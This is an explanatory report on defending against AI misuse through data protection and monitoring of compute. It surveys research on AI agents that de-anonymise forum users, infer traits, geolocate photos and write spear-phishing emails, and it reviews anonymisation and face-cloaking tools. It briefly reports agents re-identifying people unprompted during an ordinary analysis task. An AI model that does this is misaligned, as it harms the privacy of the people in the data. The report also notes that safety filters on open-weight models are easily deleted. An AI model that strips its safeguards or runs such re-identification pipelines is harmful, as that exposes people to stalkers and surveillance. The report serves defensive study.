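# Privacy-Preserving Techniques and the Monitoring of AI Resources as Defences Against AI Misuse

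## Two defences proposed against AI misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, which excludes accidents. It includes fraud with cloned voices, surveillance of dissidents, non-consensual sexual images, and help with cyberattacks or weapons. Many defences change the AI system itself, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Two others target what the misuser needs. One keeps personal information out of reach, so that an AI system has less to exploit. The other monitors the resources that go into AI, especially computing power, so that somebody notices a dangerous project while it is under way.

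*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) included both privacy protection and "monitoring of AI-relevant resources" in its research agenda, along with the shared use of AI for defence and new legislation. Twenty-six authors from 14 institutions wrote it after a two-day workshop in Oxford (Cussins, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, 2018), and they considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. On privacy, they asked what technical measures could do and what companies and states would have to do. On monitoring, they asked when it would be feasible and appropriate to watch "hardware, talent, code, and data". They did not recommend that anyone adopt either measure yet, and they gave their reasons in about three pages of an appendix.

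### Why attackers need private information

Phishing is the attempt to trick people into handing over information or money with a message that looks trustworthy. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, using their employer, friends or interests. This works better than bulk phishing but takes skilled labour, because somebody has to choose the target, research their contacts and write something plausible. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to automate much of the research and writing, so that attackers could tailor messages to thousands of people at once. They reasoned that automated spear phishing and personalised propaganda both depend on access to private information, so protecting that information should weaken both. They named two technologies for protecting it, differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much released results can reveal about one person)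 and secure multi-party computation (a way to compute a joint result without sharing the inputs). They left open how much these technologies would reduce performance and what would induce companies to adopt them.

A scam message is worth sending when p × v > c, where p is the chance that the target falls for it, v is the amount the attacker then takes, and c is the cost of producing the message. As an invented example, suppose v is $1,000 and a tailored message fools one person in 100. Each message then earns $10 on average, which hardly pays for an hour or two of skilled work. But *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) puts the price of 750 words from a commercial language model at $0.002, which would make tailoring very profitable. If data protection kept private facts from the attacker and the success rate fell to one in 10,000, there would be 99% fewer victims,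 but each message would still earn ten cents on average, fifty times its cost.

A technology that guards a hospital's database does not protect information that people publish themselves. Among other demonstrations, Brundage and colleagues cited a fully automated system, built by researchers at the security company ZeroFox, that wrote tweets tailored to the interests users had shown on Twitter. The tweets got a high rate of clicks.

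### Why watch the inputs

States already monitor fissile materials and chemical plants to enforce agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues cited those regimes as a precedent and called computing hardware an obvious candidate for similar treatment. Elsewhere in the report, they noted that researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks and that a motivated attacker with enough money can steal code, whereas powerful computers may be costly to obtain. They said much less about talent, code and data. In the appendix, they only asked whether some other input might suit monitoring better than computing power does.

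Their hopes for monitoring were modest. They thought a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources would help people judge who was likely to have offensive and defensive capabilities, and would be useful later if governments wanted enforceable limits on hardware use. Nobody was running a major public survey of this kind in 2018, and they suspected that companies and governments were keeping the best figures secret. That gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, now publishes data on AI chip sales and AI data centres. Other questions from the appendix are still difficult: what anyone would do with the information, whether games consoles should count, given that they held a large share of the world's computing power but did little AI, and whether a public ranking might encourage a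 wasteful race to own the most computing power.

But the same report also compares AI to cryptography, because both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, and have a very wide range of legitimate uses. It cites export controls on cryptography as an example of regulation that ran into difficulty, and warns against drifting into the same approach for AI. Which comparison fits seems to depend on how much specialised hardware a given misuse requires. A project that needs thousands of scarce chips is somewhat like a weapons programme that needs enriched uranium, while one that runs on a laptop is about as hard to contain as an encryption program.

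### Compute, models and who can see them in use

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. It is usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. During training, a model learns from data as the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is using the finished model to produce an answer.

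Training a large model takes many chips running for a long time. A supplier who knows the type of chip, the number and the rental period can calculate the most compute a training run could have used, without seeing the data or the code. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 1,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Inference is harder to identify this way because one answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute and looks much like any other.

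Where a model runs also affects what an outsider can see. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it in private. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stress that publication is irreversible. Download sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but they cannot recall the copies that people already have. Safeguards are also easy to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards, such as content filters, as trivial to disable. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few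 lines of code.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted models, but only by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the closest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. In cybersecurity, Barry put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in AISI's earlier internal tests. Although these estimates use different measures and models, a provider that monitors for misuse of a new capability has roughly three to seven months before people can run a comparable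 model without monitoring.

### How to judge a method that makes mistakes

Software that unmasks anonymous writers and software that flags suspicious customers both make errors. Three measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of a method's positive answers that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the method finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags.

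In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real identities they already knew. They removed the direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and had the agent search the web for the person. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong one 25 times, and in most of the remaining cases it gave no name. Its precision was therefore 90% (226 of 251) and its recall was 67% (226 of 338). These users had linked their professional profiles on the forum, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide their identities.

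The false-positive rate matters most when the thing sought is rare. One of the fictional scenarios in Brundage and colleagues has a police officer arrest an office worker on the word of a "predictive civil disruption system", telling him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy. He could have argued quite well. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning violence, and that the system catches 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It flags about 100 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so its precision is about 1%. In general,

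precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of true cases in the population. The same sum awaits a cloud company that screens all its customers for the few who mean harm. It applies to attackers as well: as Lermen and colleagues point out, when the person sought is unlikely to be among the candidates at all, any guess is likely to be wrong.

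### Four cases

People who misuse AI have very different needs. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which announced the 2018 report, mentions rogue states, criminals and terrorists. Four more specific cases show more clearly what a given tool would do.

A stalker trying to find out who is behind an anonymous account may work alone, with only the account's public posts and access to a model. He needs no leaked database and almost no compute. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built cost them between $1 and $4 per profile. They list stalkers among the threats they considered, including those who already know their victim and are looking for the account she writes under.

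A fraud group with a leaked customer database could use a model to write a personal message to everyone in it, perhaps following up by telephone with a cloned voice. The 2018 report found no publicly documented attack that used AI. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite executives who had authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. It is uncertain how common such fraud has become, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet. The group's requests to the model would be small and numerous, and each on its own may look like ordinary business correspondence.

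Another case is a state agency that profiles a whole population to pick out likely dissidents. According to Brundage and colleagues, authoritarian governments could already gather data on most of their citizens in 2018, but many could not afford to use it efficiently. AI lowers the expense by ranking people for attention and finding the few video clips worth an officer's time. Such an agency may be able to demand data by law and buy its own hardware, and it would probably deny that it was misusing anything. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "misuse" is a contentious and political word, and they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful.

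The last case is a group that rents chips from a cloud company to train a dangerous model, such as one that can design toxins or break into networks. The group may need no personal data. It does need a lot of compute, which a supplier has to provide and bill for, though it needs far less if it fine-tunes an open-weight model. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked how a cloud company could vet an AI system whose inner workings are private.

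### Preventing misuse, detecting it and raising its cost

A tool prevents misuse if it leaves the attacker unable to carry it out. For example, a company that never collects its customers' dates of birth cannot leak them to the fraud group. Detection means finding out that misuse is happening or has happened, and it helps only if somebody can then act. Brundage and colleagues warned that tracing an attack to its source is notoriously difficult. Even if the state agency's misuse is fully detected, no action may follow, because the agency answers to the government that assigned it the work.

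A defence can also leave misuse possible but make it slower, more expensive or more difficult. Anonymous writers used to be protected by the cost of identifying them. The AI systems that Lermen and colleagues tested picked up the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, but were much cheaper to use. Higher costs are most effective against attackers with many targets, whereas a stalker with a single victim would readily pay a hundred times the price. In the invented example of the scam message, once data protection has cut the expected takings to ten cents a message, any added cost above ten cents a message makes the fraud unprofitable. The two defences together can therefore make fraud unprofitable where neither would alone, at least while the fraud group depends on a hosted model whose provider can impose such a cost.

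One tool may serve several of these aims. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its users are, as both a deterrent, because bad actors have to get past them, and a way for the provider to cut off people it catches trying to defeat the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell sort such measures by when they act along what they call the Misuse Chain. Some target the capabilities an attacker needs, some target the harm as it spreads, and others, such as sanctions, come afterwards.

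These measures also affect people who mean no harm. Restrictions on capabilities can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and Anderljung and Hazell would accept them only where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests that monitoring chips might be appropriate only for catastrophic risks, and that regulators could respond to lesser harms by penalising developers afterwards. By that standard, a government might well be justified in monitoring the group on rented chips, but it would have a much weaker case for monitoring everyone's hardware to catch the stalker.

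## How AI systems identify and profile people

Re-identification means linking data without a name, or an account under a false name, to a real person. An attacker usually takes details from the data or account and looks for a second source where the same details appear with a name. Researchers could do this with tables of data long before language models, which have extended it to ordinary writing. Language models can also guess a person's traits, work out where a photograph was taken and tailor a message to its recipient.

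### Matching tables and film ratings

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, sex, date of birth and ZIP code (the US postal code). Many American states were distributing hospital records without names but with sex, date of birth and ZIP code, so anyone with both files could attach names to diagnoses. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, from a project that Sweeney leads, recounts that she used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

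Sex, ZIP code and date of birth identify people so well together because they have so many possible combinations. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates give 365,000 combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters, so most of them probably had a combination that nobody else shared. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that these three details were likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the analysis with the 2000 census and got 63%.

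Even when a person's details are unique, an attacker needs a register that includes that person to identify them. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test by Sweeney on volunteers who had given their DNA data to a research project. About 579 of them had supplied all three details. She named 241 of these (42%), and 97% of the names were correct when nicknames were counted as matches.

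People's film ratings can identify them too. Netflix published its subscribers' ratings for a competition, with numbers in place of names. In *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* (2006), Narayanan and Shmatikov compared these with ratings that people had posted under their own accounts on the film site IMDb. They had no way to confirm a match with the people involved, so they accepted one only if it scored far higher than the second-best candidate. They found two such matches in their small sample, with leads of about 28 and 15 standard deviations. The Netflix records then revealed films that at least one of the two subscribers had never rated in public.

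That attack needed a matching formula designed by hand for one kind of data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to AI agents with only general plain-language instructions. Each agent had to find one subscriber among 1,000 from a few ratings, which the researchers had made slightly inaccurate. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. With eight ratings, all of them reached at least 97%. So the agents' main advantage on this data was that nobody had to design the attack.

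### From forum posts to a name

Most of what people reveal online is written in sentences, which the older methods could not use directly. Lermen and colleagues tested their web-searching agent on interviews with scientists about how they used AI, as well as on the Hacker News users. The AI company Anthropic had published the interviews with identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no answer for the other 22. These counts depend on the researchers' own checking, because no list of the true names was available.

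An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, since nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed sets of profiles in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as jobs, places, hobbies and opinions.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the candidates whose lists are closest.
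3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the person sought and picks one or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a cut-off. A stricter cut-off gives fewer names, with fewer mistakes among them.

In the largest test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. A stalker who already knows the victim's identity could search for their account in the same way. Two other tests split individual Reddit users' histories into two profiles each, and the system had to match them. One test separated posts in a general film forum from posts in smaller film forums, and the other separated earlier comments from later ones, with a one-year gap between them. The table gives recall at 99% and 90%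 precision. The older method is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Test | Older method, 99% precision | New system, 99% precision | New system, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from the reasoning stage. Embeddings alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, because the right candidate was often near the top of the list but not first.

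The film result is so low because the system had only opinions about films to compare, and for 48% of the users, the two halves of their history had just one film in common. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of the users with ten or more films in common. People who post more are easier to find, which is a problem for anyone who uses a pseudonym to talk freely.

### Easy targets and missing ones

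Researchers need to know the right answers to score such a test, so their subjects tend to be people who are easy to find, such as the Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, web addresses and account names from those users' profiles but kept employers, cities and the names of colleagues, including some details that a careful person would never have posted. The Reddit tests avoid this bias but have another, because two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official account and their secret one.

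The web-searching agent did worse when posts contained less detail. It named 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a forum for software engineers. Many of those seeking advice described their work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project.

The gap between results on artificial and real data is wider still for interviews. For *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of these. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which cover many occupations besides science, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). They used a smaller model for this search and generally required the same name in at least three of four runs, so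 a more determined attacker might find more. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches in the same collection, but it also counts cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

Occupation makes a large difference. On average, the models Wen and Li tested gave a confident and correct answer for 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are on public record and together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares credits with the rest of the cast.

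In the main tests by Lermen and colleagues, everyone sought was also somewhere in the candidate pool. A real attacker often searches for people who are not there. The researchers express the effect on precision as

precision = π × r / (π × r + π × m + (1 − π) × a),

where π is the share of the people sought who are in the pool, r is recall, m is the share of those present who get a wrong name, and a is the share of those absent who get any name at all.

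Suppose an attacker looks for the owners of 10,000 accounts, with r at 45%, m at 0.5% and a assumed to be 0.5%. If all the owners are in the pool, the system gives 4,500 correct names and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. If only 100 are in the pool, it gives 45 correct names and about 50 wrong ones, and precision falls to 47%. If only ten are, precision falls to 8%. Such errors are a minor nuisance to a fraudster, but they are much more harmful when a police force uses the list, because almost everyone named on it is an innocent stranger.

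The attacker can respond with a stricter cut-off. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9% of the people present at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000 of the people searched for were in the pool. But by their own formula, that requires a false-match rate of about one in a million among absent people, and they tested about 5,000 absent people, far too few to measure such a rate. The 9% is best read as a sign that a few people stand out very clearly.

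### Why the price matters more than the skill

The cost of identifying anonymous writers used to protect most of them, but the agent costs only $1 to $4 a profile. Running it on all 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the LinkedIn test would cost between $89,000 and $356,000. Few stalkers could pay that, and none would need to profile every account, but it is a small sum for a state agency that wants to identify its critics.

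Models are sometimes better than humans at identifying people. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers chose the right author of an anonymous scientific paper 11% of the time, and models did so 42% of the time. This gives scientists who review papers anonymously for journals some reason to worry. For most other people, the lower price of identification is enough to raise the risk, even if the software is no better than a patient human.

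The capability is also hard to withhold. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best configurations that Wen and Li tested. Without web search, these two and a third open-weight model still named 15% to 28% of the people, using what they had learned in training. Providers of hosted models can see the requests to summarise, search and rank that are used to identify someone, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably tell these from innocent work. Models also sometimes identify people without being asked. When Ko and colleagues gave agents an ordinary analysis task on data that happened to allow re-identification, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

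### Guessing traits from posts and adverts

An attacker may not need a person's name. A fraudster can use someone's age and occupation, and a government may need only a list of accounts whose owners hold opinions it disapproves of. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, a system that reads a user's posts in batches and keeps a running profile. One Reddit user revealed his height by worrying about whether he would fit into a small sports car.

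On a set of 300 invented people with known traits, AutoProfiler running GPT-5 got occupation right 98% of the time, location 90%, age 85% and income 79%. A profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 with the older GPT-4, which the researchers estimated was 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than a human profiler. The figures for real Reddit users are less certain because the researchers didn't know the users' true traits and could only judge whether the posts supported each inference.

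Traits can reveal a person's name, much as Sweeney's three details can. Du and colleagues entered the traits of the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles into LinkedIn's search filters. Fewer than five candidates remained for each user, and in one case location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the results to a single person. In the wider sample, however, users who revealed sensitive information tended to reveal less about their identity.

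AI can also profile people who never post. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, inferred personal traits using only the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Facebook's software chooses adverts partly by predicting who will respond, so the selection reflects the person. Anyone who can see the page, such as the maker of a browser extension, could collect these adverts. From each person's full history of adverts, a model guessed gender correctly for 75% of people, age bracket for 41% and preferred party for 40%. Random guesses in line with the census and election figures would have been correct for 50%, 15% and 20%.

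Those results are better than chance but are a poor basis for decisions about individuals. The model scored 62% on employment status, but answering "full-time" for everybody would have scored 57%, and its guesses at income were hardly better than chance. In a smaller comparison on single browsing sessions, the best models beat human judges on education and employment and roughly matched them on gender, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. A party that wants to send different messages to different voters could tolerate many errors at that price.

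*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that some models, given only a username, could look up the person's social media profile and infer their demographics with moderate to high accuracy.

### Locating photographs and searching for faces

A photograph can reveal the location of a home, workplace or refuge, even after the owner has removed the coordinates that a phone stores in the file. AI models that accept images can estimate the location from clues such as buildings, plants and road markings. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, found that models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media, which are the kind a stalker would have.

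*GeoShield* (2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model worked out the location to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes what may be the same test, on 50 private selfies, and says that o3 was much more accurate than people without special training. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that a revealing caption substantially raised accuracy on Korean street scenes, and that the input mattered more than the model's size. All of these tests are from 2025, and current models are probably better.

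To identify the person in a picture, face search software turns the face into a list of numbers, much like a text embedding, and compares it with the lists for a large collection of photographs, often copied from the web (a practice that some laws now restrict). It therefore threatens even people who have written nothing online, including a stranger photographed in the street. The search fails if the collection has no picture of that person, and a larger collection gives more opportunities for a false match. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per ten million comparisons, a search through 100 million photographs would return about ten wrong people. An attacker who also knew the person's city and approximate age could rule out most of them.

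### Phishing with personal details

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing on 101 volunteers, from researching each target to producing the finished email. The software searched the web for each person and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Of the people who received an email written by AI without human help, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% for AI emails that a person had corrected and 12% for ordinary scam emails.

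Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 35% to 72%. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and they were expecting marketing emails. A click is also only the first step towards losing money.

The human experts wrote a single email offering a research collaboration and sent it to every target in their group. The AI emails drew on each person's projects and colleagues but did no better. The experts may have needed to know only that the targets were students and researchers.

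Larger experiments do find that personal details make messages more effective, though modestly. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages at four levels of personalisation. The most personalised messages scored about 8 points higher than the least personalised on a 100-point scale of how convincing they were. Participants said they would open the link in 37% of cases, and each extra level of personalisation raised the odds of this by 28%, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used information from public social media, participants were less suspicious of the more personalised emails.

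This weakens the case for data protection as a defence against phishing. The earlier example of the scam message assumed that hiding private facts would cut the success rate a hundredfold. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, tailored emails were less than five times as successful as an ordinary scam, and part of that difference must come from better writing, which needs no personal data. Cheap automation also makes more people worth attacking. The same researchers estimate that it could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

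## Removing identifying details from text and images

A hospital that shares its notes with researchers, or a person about to post on a forum, can alter the data first so that less of it points to anybody. Some details, such as a full name or a passport number, are direct identifiers, because each can identify a person on its own. Others are quasi-identifiers, which identify people only in combination, as sex, date of birth and ZIP code did in Sweeney's work. This invented post contains both:

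> I'm Ruth Calder, and my number is 07700 900142. In March 2019 I moved to Ellisport to run the only veterinary practice on the island. Last winter, three weeks after giving birth to twins, I operated on the seal that was on the evening news.

### Deleting names and numbers

The oldest method looks for things with a recognisable form. Rules catch telephone numbers and email addresses by their pattern. Named-entity recognition, which is software trained to label words as people, places, organisations or dates, catches many of the rest. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines the two. If it worked perfectly, such a tool would turn the post into this:

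> I'm [PERSON], and my number is [PHONE]. In [DATE] I moved to [PLACE] to run the only veterinary practice on the island. Last winter, three weeks after giving birth to twins, I operated on the seal that was on the evening news.

The text still mentions the island's only vet, the seal and the twins, so anyone who searches for the news story will probably find the name within minutes.

The tools often miss identifying details. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector trained on one collection of medical notes that found only 39% of the names in another, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, ran 12 tools on artificial transcripts about people with realistic combinations of traits, then had a language model guess the details from what was left. They counted a person as re-identified if the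 model recovered a direct identifier, or if the traits it recovered would probably fit fewer than five people in the United States. On average, 44% of people were still identifiable when the transcripts stated details in a standard form, and 69% when they used slang or odd formatting. Presidio's rates were 41% and 77%, and it did far worse in Spanish and Chinese than in English. Microsoft's commercial tool, Azure, had the lowest rates (22% and 33%), partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. The people in this test all had unusual combinations of traits, so the rates would be lower for a random sample of the public.

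### Why a text without names can still identify someone

Even a perfect name detector would miss quasi-identifiers, which are details that can identify someone when combined. Krčo and colleagues also tested texts that contained no direct identifiers. With nine quasi-identifiers in the text, 60% of people were still identifiable after Presidio had cleaned it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives an example from children's cancer care, where a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient.

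An attacker who already knows a little about someone can use that knowledge to find their record. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, gave a search program three reworded facts about each patient in a set of medical case descriptions. The program picked the right description 92% of the time from the originals and 79% of the time after Azure's tool removed the personal details. By their measure, 74% of the information remained. The descriptions came from medical exam questions, which have few names to remove, so this was a hard test for such a tool.

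Different details in a text can also reveal the same fact. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses a comment whose writer says they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A tool that deleted only one of these statements would score 50% on the usual measure, the share of sensitive phrases removed, but the writer's age would be just as easy to work out.

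*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) takes this further and argues that nobody can claim to preserve privacy by cleaning free text, since private information has no fixed form for software to find, and removing all of it might mean removing almost all the text. Cleaning does seem unable to guarantee privacy, but it can still help, because an attacker who has to work harder for each name will get fewer of them.

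### Replacing details with broader ones

Instead of deleting a town, an editor can replace it with its region. The text stays true and readable, and more people fit it. The difficulty is in choosing how broad to go. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, let a language model decide. For each sensitive phrase, the model lists five broader terms, from the most specific to the vaguest. It then tries to guess the original phrase from each term and the rest of the document, and the system keeps the most specific term that defeats the guesses. In their example, "Catholic" could become "Christian", but the model can guess the original from that, so the system settles on "monotheist". Names and numbers simply become labels. The post might come out like this:

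> I'm PERSON 1, and my number is CODE 1. In the late 2010s I moved to a coastal town to run a rural veterinary practice. Last winter I operated on a wild animal that was in the media, soon after having children.

There may be hundreds of rural vets near a coast, but few have treated a wild animal that made the news, so a persistent searcher could still find her. The result also assumes that someone had marked the seal and the twins as sensitive. Pilán and colleagues started from court documents in which law students had marked such phrases by hand. Deleting the phrases removed 22% of the documents' meaning, by the researchers' own measure. Replacing them with broader terms kept considerably more of the meaning and raised the estimated risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point, from roughly 10%. However, the simulated attacker was a small model with a fixed set of background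 documents, and an agent that could search the web would probably do better.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Staab and colleagues anonymise text using two language models, one of which acts as an attacker. The attacker infers whatever it can about the writer, such as age, sex, location and occupation, and gives its reasons. The second model uses those inferences to rewrite the passages that led to them. The attacker then tries again on the new version, and the process repeats until it can infer nothing more or the models reach a set number of rounds.

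With the post about the seal, the first round might infer a female vet on a small island, and the rewriter would remove the island and the animal. The second might still infer her sex from the birth. After a few rounds, this could be left:

> A few years ago I moved to take over a small practice. Last winter I handled a case that got some attention, at a busy time for my family.

The only clues left in the edited text are a move, a practice and a family, which could describe many dentists and solicitors. But the text would be useless to a researcher studying how rural vets cope with new babies.

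In a test on 426 profiles of real Reddit users, GPT-4 correctly inferred 87% of the personal attributes from the original comments. It inferred 66% from Azure's versions of the comments, 45% from comments rewritten over three rounds and 42% after five rounds. Precise details were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in about 1% of cases but still named the right country in 46%. People in a separate study found the rewritten comments much more readable than Azure's, which were full of asterisks. Each round of rewriting cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

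GPT-4 did worse in five rounds without the attacker's feedback than in two rounds with it. The method also depends on knowing what to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact list of attributes in their test, 2% of people were still identifiable from plainly stated details. With five attributes chosen at random from that list, the figure was 44%, and with Presidio's generic list it was 56%. A person about to post doesn't know which details an attacker will use, and standard lists leave some out, such as a seal.

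*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces AURA, a system that starts with a web-searching agent. The agent looks for anything in the text that could identify the writer and adds what it finds to the list of things to hide. AURA then rewrites only the risky passages, produces several versions and picks one that reveals little while keeping as much of the content as it can. The researchers tested it on their 53 matches from the Anthropic interviews. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speaker from each cleaned version. The researchers measured usefulness as the share of links between a speaker's background and their views that another model could still recover.

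| Method | Interviews re-identified, of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting, Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed instructions, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, left about twice as many interviews identifiable as the brief ones did. A method that adds mathematically calibrated noise left no interviews identifiable at its strictest setting, but it also reduced their usefulness to zero.

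These interviews were the most exposed of 1,250, so ordinary ones should be safer than the table suggests. But the attacking models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) are well behind the best available in December 2026, and the researchers warn that such protection is hard to future-proof. Once a rewritten text is published, future models can be used to attack it too.

Using a hosted model to remove identifying details also means sending the original text to the model's provider. Open-weight models avoid this. AURA worked about as well with two open-weight models as with GPT-4.1, and *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains smaller models to rewrite text and check their own output.

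### Cloaking faces

Blurring a face hides it from everyone, including the friends the photograph was meant for. Cloaking tools try to fool only face recognisers, which are programs that compare faces as lists of numbers. A cloak slightly changes many pixels, in a pattern calculated to shift the list produced from the photograph away from the one the person's face would normally produce. If a recogniser's collection contains only cloaked pictures of someone, an ordinary photograph of them, such as one taken in the street, should fail to match. The user can't inspect the recogniser that a stalker or police force will use, so the tool calculates the pattern using other recognisers and relies on it working on that one too.

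*Fawkes* (2020) made the idea popular and reported complete success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021) offered a stronger cloak and pointed out that the Fawkes tests used a collection of only 50 images and that the distortion was often visible. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) objected that the user has to act before whoever runs the recogniser. Once the user has chosen a cloak and published the photograph, they can never change the copies that others take. This gives the operator two easy ways to defeat the cloak.

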